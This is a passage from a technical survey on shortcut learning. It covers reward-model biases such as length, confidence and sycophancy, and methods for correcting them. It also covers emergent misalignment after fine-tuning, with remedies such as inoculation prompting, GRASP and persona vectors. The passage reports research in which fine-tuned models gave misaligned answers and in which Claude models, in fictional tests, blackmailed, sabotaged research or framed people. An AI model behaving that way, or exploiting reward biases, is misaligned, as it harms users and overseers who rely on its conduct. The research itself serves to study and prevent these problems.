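| Tent | 56.5 | 9.0 | 83.6 | 55.0 |
| SAR | 58.1 | 11.8 | 82.9 | 53.6 |
| EATA | 60.7 | 17.6 | 80.7 | 52.2 |
| DeYO | 78.0 | 65.6 | 87.2 | 72.0 |
| DualTTA | 82.1 | 68.8 | 88.4 | 72.5 |

Tent, SAR and EATA all lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets, although Tent and SAR raised average accuracy on Waterbirds. Tent does work well against some other shifts. When Nguyen and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and simulated weather, Tent raised a transformer's average accuracy from 39.8% to 53.0%.

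DeYO and DualTTA avoid the damage by assuming that the core feature is the object's shape. This assumption suits birds on different backgrounds and digits in different colours. It would help less on UrbanCars, where one shortcut is another object beside the car, because shuffling the patches destroys the shape of both. These methods also need more compute per query than a fixed correction, since they run the model on altered copies of each image and then update the model's parameters.

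## Do these methods work on reward models for language models?

A reward model stands in for human judges while a language model is being trained. People compare two answers to the same prompt x and pick the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The reward model r learns to give y⁺ a higher score by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers y⁺. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers, so any feature more common in the preferred answers can gain weight, whether or not it makes them better.

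Length is the best-documented shortcut of this kind. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models also tend to favour lists and other rich formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on two other shortcuts. It reports that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer, and that reward models give an otherwise identical answer a higher score when it states more confidence.

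### Why optimization enlarges the bias

The next stage of training adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model has learned from its data to predict that people will prefer the longer one 60% of the time, a score difference of 0.41. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the longer one 98% of the time.

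Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The rankings don't change, so the reward model's accuracy on test pairs stays the same, but the longer answer's share rises to 99.97%. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce quite different language models.

Optimization also causes a distribution shift, because the language model starts to write answers unlike the ones that people compared. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that true quality begins to fall once the language model has moved far enough from its starting point.

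### Changing the preference data

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the shortcut. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add ties to the training data and pick each "winner" at random. Any weight on the shortcut then makes the model favor one answer when the label is random, which raises the loss. The ties don't directly affect the weights on the core features, because those features are the same in both answers.

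In a linear model with small score differences, and with shortcuts that vary equally in every direction, the shortcut's weight shrinks to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\tau}$$

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and τ measure how much the shortcut varies in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 75% ordinary pairs, the fraction is 0.75 if λ and τ are equal and 0.375 if τ is five times λ. Collecting more ordinary pairs does not help, because the weight depends on the data's distribution, not its size.

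Moya and colleagues tested this on language models that had to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while features such as the building's age were shortcuts. The accuracies in per cent were:

| | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

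With ties, the model did better when the correlation reversed than when it disappeared. A model that still relied on the shortcut should do worse when the correlation reverses, so the ties may have overcorrected, or one test may be harder than the other.

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues examine which ties are worth including. A tie changes the model only if the model currently scores the two answers differently, so they choose the ties with the largest score differences. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on a similar hotel task and on a safety task in which the number of emojis was the shortcut. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

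The language-model experiments in both papers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The shortcuts were also artificial, so the researchers could construct exact ties. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, concedes that training on ties can't make a model better than those judgments. If careful judges share a bias with hasty ones, the ties will contain it too.

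Crome, a method by Pragya Srivastava and colleagues, works without a list of shortcuts. A language model writes a rubric of the qualities that matter for a prompt, and the rubric guides the creation of extra training pairs. Lamparth and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B, when trained against a reward model that used Crome, had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 52.4% with the ordinary reward model. When the Crome reward model instead picked the best of several answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

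Other methods keep the original pairs and reweight them. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits answers during training without changing their meaning, and gives less weight to pairs whose score difference changes a lot after the edit. Wang and colleagues use RM-Bench to help choose the weights. This benchmark contains each answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the wrong answer does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

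Their method, patterning, samples many slight variations of a trained reward model and measures how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on the benchmark. This gives the pair's susceptibility:

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_{\text{benchmark}},\;\ell_{\text{pair}}-L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

If χ is positive, giving the pair more weight should raise the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues calculated the weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, then retrained it. They used either three targets, one for each difficulty level, or fifteen, which also separate subjects such as code and safety.

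Before the change, a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard ones, worse than guessing. The table shows the changes in percentage points. It includes SteerRM, an inference-time method that its developers tested on a different reward model, and results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
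|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | – |

The gains on RM-Bench are weaker evidence than they seem because the same benchmark defined the targets, and accuracy fell on RewardBench 2. But the weights transferred well to Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to capture something about the data and not just about one model.

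With three targets, accuracy fell by 44 points on Easy pairs about requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to training pairs in which people preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs less weight because the preferred answer was longer, even though it was also better.

### Changing the reward model

Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2024. It gives the reward model two final layers, trained so that one layer's score correlates with answer length and the other's does not. Only the second layer is used after training. The first resembles the branch that absorbs a shortcut in image and text classifiers. Chen and colleagues found that ODIN produced better language models than an ordinary reward model at the same answer length. Two later teams did not reproduce the advantage, according to Lamparth and colleagues.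 In one test, the language model trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons with the one trained on an uncorrected reward model and lost 31%. In the other, it did worse than before reinforcement learning, so that attempt may simply have failed.

CausalRM, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't need a named shortcut. It splits the latent representation h into a causal part z₁ and a non-causal part z₂, and computes the reward from z₁ alone. The network minimizes

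$$L_{\text{pref}}(z_1)+\lambda_1K(z_1)+\lambda_2K(z_2)+\lambda_3\lVert h-d(z_1,z_2)\rVert^2-\lambda_4L_{\text{adv}}(z_2)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The K terms limit how much information each part carries, and the fourth term requires that a decoder d can reconstruct h from the two parts together. In the last term, a second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from z₂, while gradient reversal trains the network to make those predictions inaccurate.

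Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better language models on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and agreement. But it isn't clear from the objective why length should end up in z₂. Length predicts preferences in the training data, so the first term rewards keeping it in z₁ and the last term pushes it out of z₂. The limit on information in z₁ may remove weak cues, but it would remove a weak core feature just as easily.

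Ignavier Ng and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a method can recover the core features, assuming that hidden variables, some core and some spurious, generate the text according to a particular causal graph. Lamparth and colleagues object that preference data can't establish whether the graph is right, and that the experiments were small or synthetic. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that pooled data alone can't identify the stable feature, because the assumed graph supplies the missing information.

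Two other methods penalize dependence on shortcuts. DIR, published by Zhuo Li and colleagues in December 2025, uses information theory, which in principle also captures non-linear dependence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that its experiments don't distinguish removing bias from improving at the task in general. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) addresses several shortcuts at once and brings the correlation with three of them close to zero. That result doesn't show what happens to other shortcuts.

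### Correcting the scores without retraining

SteerRM finds features related to style with a sparse autoencoder and suppresses them while the reward model runs, so unlike patterning, it needs no retraining. Its gains and losses on RM-Bench were almost the same as those of patterning with fifteen targets, as the table above shows. Another configuration, which used examples from RM-Bench itself to find the features, gained 13.2 points on Hard pairs.

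Two simpler methods correct for length. Zeyu Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it from the scores. Daniel Fein and colleagues remove a length direction from the reward model's last hidden layer, as in latent orthogonalization. Lamparth and colleagues tested both methods by generating 64 answers to each prompt with Llama 3.2 1B and using five reward models to select the best one.

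Across all prompts together, the curve reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are only used to compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the five reward models, the correlation changed sign, so shorter answers now tended to score higher. The pooled correlation didn't show this because it also reflects differences between prompts.

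The table shows how often the chosen answers beat those chosen without a correction on AlpacaEval, in per cent and adjusted for length:

| | DeBERTa | Llama 8B (Allen) | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve subtracted | 50.4 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Length direction removed | 54.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

Most of these effects are small. Removing the length direction helped four of the five reward models, but both corrections made the Allen model's choices worse. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, subtracting the curve lowered the Allen model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

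### How one bias can replace another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one shortcut can redirect optimization to others, much like the Whac-a-Mole effect in image classifiers. They call this reward bias substitution. If the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward adds g per unit of each feature, optimization shifts the average features by

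$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,g$$

Suppose that β is 1, length and stated confidence both have variance 1, and the reward model gives one point per unit of each. A correction then removes the reward for length. The effect depends on how the two features correlate in the starting model's answers:

| Correlation | Shift in length, before and after correction | Shift in confidence, before and after correction |
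|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0, 0 | +1.0, +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5, +0.5 | +1.5, +1.0 |

In the first row, cautious answers tend to be longer because they contain more qualifications, so the reward for length was limiting the rise in confidence. Removing it doubles that rise, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all three rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and all the test results are identical, but the correction has a different outcome in each:

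- a clean success, in which true quality rises and no other shortcut changes
- a success in which another shortcut also changes
- substitution, in which another shortcut changes and quality does not rise
- overcorrection, in which quality falls and no other shortcut changes

No test on fixed answers can tell these apart, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. To tell them apart, it is enough to measure quality and the other shortcuts in the optimized model's own answers. However, substitution is defined broadly to include any change in another shortcut, even a reduction like the one in the last row of the table.

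Their main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens and trained four models for each value of λ. They then tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which has open-ended ones:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
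|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the models were less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%, so the size of the damage is uncertain. Training without a penalty did not cause this damage.

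This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that the penalty shifted optimization toward confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test directly whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because of a 256-token limit, so there was little length bias to correct, and the strongest penalty may have been too strong.

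Sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, did not change clearly in this experiment. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsing replies, but the evidence is only a correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward bias. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these it fell only in the new tests described above. Another twelve reported better language models but did not measure enough other shortcuts to rule out the substitution of one shortcut for another. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the language model's quality. None measured changes in confidence after optimization.

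They propose that anyone who claims to have removed a bias should:

1. Use the corrected reward model to select answers or briefly train a language model, and measure the quality of the results with an independent judge.
2. Measure other shortcuts in those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
4. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, since this alone changes the strength of optimization.

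If quality falls, one suggested check is to apply only part of the correction. If some partial correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

These tests can rule out substitution only among the features that someone measures. They also need a trustworthy measure of quality. TriviaQA has an answer key, but people often use reward models for advice or essays because no such measure exists.

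### When a longer answer is better

All the length corrections above treat length as a shortcut for every prompt. In 2025, Yuyan Bu and colleagues tested this assumption on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu's team found two such corrections, balancing the data by length and separating length from quality as in ODIN, more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts. Both also lowered its overall accuracy.

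Suppose, for example, that half of all prompts ask for an explanation, and people prefer the longer answer in 80% of those pairs. The other half ask for a single fact, and people prefer the longer answer in 40%. A reward model that used only length would be right in 60% of all pairs if it always chose the longer answer, and in 50% if a correction removed the effect of length. A model that also used the type of prompt, choosing the longer answer for explanations and the shorter one for facts, would be right in 70%.

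Bu and colleagues' own method works in this way. It keeps separate scores for quality and length, and learns from the prompt how much length should count:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)+w(x)\,r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

They trained language models against three corrected reward models and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of a model trained without any correction, which averaged 261 tokens:

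| | Won | Lost | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data balanced by length | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| Separate heads, length discarded | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 |

Only the prompt-dependent version improved on the uncorrected model, though the result comes from a single training run. Balancing the data made answers shorter than they were before reinforcement learning, when they averaged 198 tokens.

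The method still learns the weight w(x) from people's preferences, so it can learn where people reward length but cannot detect whether they are right to do so. If people like padded explanations, it will learn to reward length in explanations and keep the padding.

Agreement with the user raises the same problem. Agreeing is a fault when the user is wrong, but a correct answer has to agree when the user is right. A correction that makes the score independent of agreement would therefore penalize some correct answers. A better correction would have to depend on whether the user's claim is true.

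## Can these methods stop fine-tuning from teaching a language model unwanted traits?

Fine-tuning on example answers can also teach a language model more than people intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

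*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause the problem.

### A malicious persona as the shortcut

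Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as shortcut learning. In their account, the way people create a dataset determines both the task, writing vulnerable code, and a malicious persona that all the examples share. The two always occur together, so the data don't show which the model should learn. This is like a version of Waterbirds with every bird on its matching background, except that the persona is a trait of the answers rather than a cue in the input.

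They write the model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x)$$

Fine-tuning on the insecure code raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including prompts about history or cooking.

Bayes' rule shows why the users' stated purpose would matter. Suppose the odds of a malicious persona rather than a helpful one start at one to a million, and the malicious persona is twice as likely to write each insecure answer. Twenty such answers multiply those odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the two personas about equally likely. But if the user asked for insecure code, a helpful persona would write it too, so each answer is about equally likely under both personas and barely changes the odds.

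### Rival explanations

The cause is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models, data and training methods, so their results are hard to compare.

Some of the best evidence for personas comes from changing a model's internal features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that fine-tuning had strengthened, such as ones for sarcasm and deception. Steering individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it lowered misaligned models' rates of such answers nearly to their original levels. These features can therefore cause misalignment, although fine-tuning may also cause it in other ways.

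*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. In support, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause some misalignment, though much less. But erosion alone doesn't explain why the same code had such different effects depending on why users asked for it. A third explanation, from Anna Soligo and colleagues, is that becoming misaligned in general takes smaller parameter changes than becoming misaligned on just one task. This is compatible with the shortcut account, since networks often learn whichever solution is easier.

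Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning does not switch a model to a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the average training example in the original model's latent representation. The farther away a question was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. On a different set of questions, the average correlation was −0.75 for four fine-tuned models but only −0.08 when the original models were told to act evil instead.

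That comparison is weaker than the averages suggest. For one of the four models, Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 with either method. Li and colleagues also averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest. Distance therefore probably predicts the answer to a single question less well. A persona that appears more readily on prompts similar to the training data would fit both their results and the steering experiments.

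The difficulty of measuring misalignment adds to the uncertainty. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few examples of good behavior seemed to undo misalignment almost at once.

### Asking for the trait during training

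Making the requests for insecure code legitimate is one way to change what the data imply about the assistant. Inoculation prompting is another, and it doesn't require rewriting the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training data, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

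They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. As with the branch that absorbs a shortcut, the gradient shrinks when the right answer is already likely. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the size of the gradient on that word's score falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

To test this, they first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the explanation may be incomplete.

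The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a grading rule, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't help, and "evil" alone worked less well than wording that mentioned malice.

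### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They tested fine-tuned models on the same eight questions with and without such a resemblance, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

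| Remedy for insecure code | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational requests | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Training on harmless chats worked much better after the insecure code than when mixed with it. The educational result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3% with the same kind of prompt.

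Inoculation prompting left a similar problem. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was repeated at test time, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it itself.

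These remedies still reduce misalignment in normal use. But a test without any of the training context can miss the problem, much as a random test set does in image classification.

### When clean data help and when they don't

Adding clean data can even strengthen an unwanted trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that examples with little effect by themselves could teach a model a hidden trait once clean, contrasting examples were added. They explain this with a regression in which two features always occur together in the original data, so the data don't show which one goes with the trait until the clean examples resolve the ambiguity. Contrasting examples help an image classifier separate a bird from its background in the same way, but here they make a harmful link clearer.

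The experiments mostly used two small language models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. But they show that checking a dataset by itself may not reveal what a model will learn from it when it is part of a larger mixture.

Kaczér and colleagues got better results by choosing the clean examples carefully. They score each candidate by how much harder it is for deliberately misaligned models to predict than for an aligned one:

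$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

Here L is the average loss per token of the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. Examples with high scores should push training away from misalignment. Many of these were refusals, which made the models' answers to general questions less coherent, so the team filtered them out. The remaining examples gave the best overall balance of the methods the team compared. Randomly chosen examples were less effective against misalignment and made answers less coherent.

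### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well data-level remedies generalize in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to remove misbehaviour seen in fictional tests, where Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They attribute it mainly to gaps in the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of chats and rarely covered models acting on their own. The misbehaviour did not come from a narrow fine-tuning dataset.

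Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaves well, lowered its misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, and to about 1% with more data. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The model may have learned to behave well in scenarios of that type without changing much elsewhere.

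They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This improved the original test results as much as before, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and did better on the audits. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

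In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was about blackmail. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods generalize better, and tested them mainly on two sizes of Claude model.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, which applies the projection from latent orthogonalization to a language model's activations during fine-tuning. People first inspect directions in the activations and select those that represent the unwanted concept. The method then removes these directions at every training step, so the model has to learn the task without them.

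Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that this requires people to know the unwanted concept in advance, and that it can remove information the task needs. Their own method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and changes the gradient. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction ΔW to it. GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way, which teaches it both the task and the unwanted trait.
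2. For each correction ΔW, find the pair of unit vectors u and v that belong to its largest singular value. Of all the patterns of the form uvᵀ, this one accounts for the largest part of the correction. The vector v describes which inputs it responds to, and u describes what it adds to the output.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start, removing this pattern from the gradient g at every step:

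$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

The inner product ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. If u and v are both (1, 0), for example, the pattern is a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Fine-tuning leaves in place whatever the original model stored along this pattern but can't add to it. However, a little of the pattern can return because the usual optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients before applying them. In one experiment, the pattern's share of the correction was still, on average, 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning.

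### When does GRASP find the right direction?

The method uses no labels, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rely on three assumptions to tell the trait from the task. The trait has to push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task has to be varied enough to spread its effect roughly evenly over many directions. The link between trait and task has to be improbable under the original model, so that the trait produces much larger gradients than the task.

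Let R be the average strength of the trait's gradient divided by that of the task's, and let r be the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough data, their theorem guarantees that the match between uvᵀ and the trait's true direction, where 1 is perfect, is at least

$$1-\frac{2}{R\sqrt r}$$

With R = 5 and r = 16, the formula guarantees a match of at least 0.9. With R = 1 and r = 4, its lower bound is 0, so it provides no guarantee.

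If the task produces the largest singular value, GRASP blocks part of the task instead of the trait. For example, if the trait changes the weights by 2 in one direction and the task changes them by 3, 1, 1 and 1 in four others, GRASP blocks the direction of size 3. This removes 75% of the task's effect, measured by squared size, and leaves the trait untouched. This problem could arise with a simple task, such as always answering in a fixed format, or with one that is very unfamiliar to the model.

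Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reply that the theorem's guarantee does not cover such cases, and that users can inspect the direction before removing it. They also recommend checking for a clear gap between the largest singular value and the next. A gap shows that one direction dominates, but not whether that direction represents the trait or the task. Someone still has to test what removing it does, which is difficult if nobody knows what trait to look for.

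### Three tests of GRASP

The researchers tested GRASP on insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter model, and on bad medical advice and financial posts from Reddit with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The financial posts leaned politically right, and the researchers checked whether the model's answers on other political topics would shift too. They chose all three datasets because the assumptions plausibly held for them.

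| | Code: misaligned answers | Code: task score | Medical: misaligned answers | Medical: task score (0–5) | Finance: political lean | Finance: quality of advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 39.9% | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 0.5% | 84.8% | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after fine-tuning | – | – | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
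| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The code score is the share of completions with a vulnerability, and the medical score measures how closely answers to medical questions follow the style of the training data. Political lean runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right). In the code experiment, ablation during fine-tuning uses directions that people selected, while the other two experiments use GRASP's directions.

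The code experiment is the best evidence that GRASP found the trait rather than the task, because blocking the direction removed the misalignment and preserved nearly all of the task score. GRASP has only a small advantage over concept ablation in reducing misalignment, since 0.5% of the 800 test answers is 4 answers. The difference in task score is more convincing, although the concept ablation figures appear to come from the earlier paper, whose set-up may have differed.

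In the finance experiment, GRASP removed more than half of the political drift. It also produced better advice than ordinary fine-tuning, but the original model's advice was much better than both, so the training data were poorly suited to teaching this task.

Using labels to find the direction did not improve GRASP. A version that compared activations from misaligned and aligned answers reduced misalignment in the code experiment to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but misalignment rose to 3.3% after two. Blocking one direction doesn't stop a model from learning the same trait through another. When GRASP used its own directions, misalignment stayed at 0.0% after two and three passes.

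### Steering after training or during it

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to control traits such as malice. As Kaczér and colleagues describe the method, a model answers the same questions once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. The persona vector is the difference between its average activations:

$$e=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{helpful}}$$

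After fine-tuning, people can subtract a multiple of e from the activations h on every query. Alternatively, they can add it during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards, which Chen and colleagues call preventive steering:

$$\text{after: } h-\alpha e\qquad\qquad\text{during: } h+\alpha e$$

Steering a model toward malice during fine-tuning prevents it from learning malice for the same reason that inoculation prompting works. Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of 3 units along the direction e. If steering already supplies those 3 units, the weights don't have to change in that direction, and the shift disappears when the steering stops.

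Steering after training needs no further training, but it adds a step to every query and can damage useful abilities. *FineSteer* (2026) warns that strong steering may make a model less helpful on general questions. A fixed subtraction is also a poor fit for conditional misalignment, because it changes the activations by the same amount whether or not a prompt has triggered the trait.

Ablation after training, a related correction, removes a direction instead of subtracting a fixed amount. In the medical experiment, it reduced misalignment to 0.3% but had large side effects. The model refused 65 of 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and engaged with only 33% of the medical questions.

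The direction also has to suit the particular model. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing a misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing one found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

Preventive steering adds no computation to each query, but it can interfere with learning. Kaczér and colleagues found it very effective against emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, and the models' answers stayed coherent. It also made models worse at learning narrow tasks that involved bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which matters if someone needs that behaviour for research. In reinforcement learning, it could stop a model from learning the task at all, probably because the model learns from its own answers, and a model steered towards malice may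 produce too few good ones to earn any reward.

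## Do the gains hold under a different distribution shift?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and test it on a few benchmarks, usually under the shift it was designed for. Researchers who compare many methods under the same conditions tend to find smaller gains, and only under some kinds of shift.

### Many methods, one protocol

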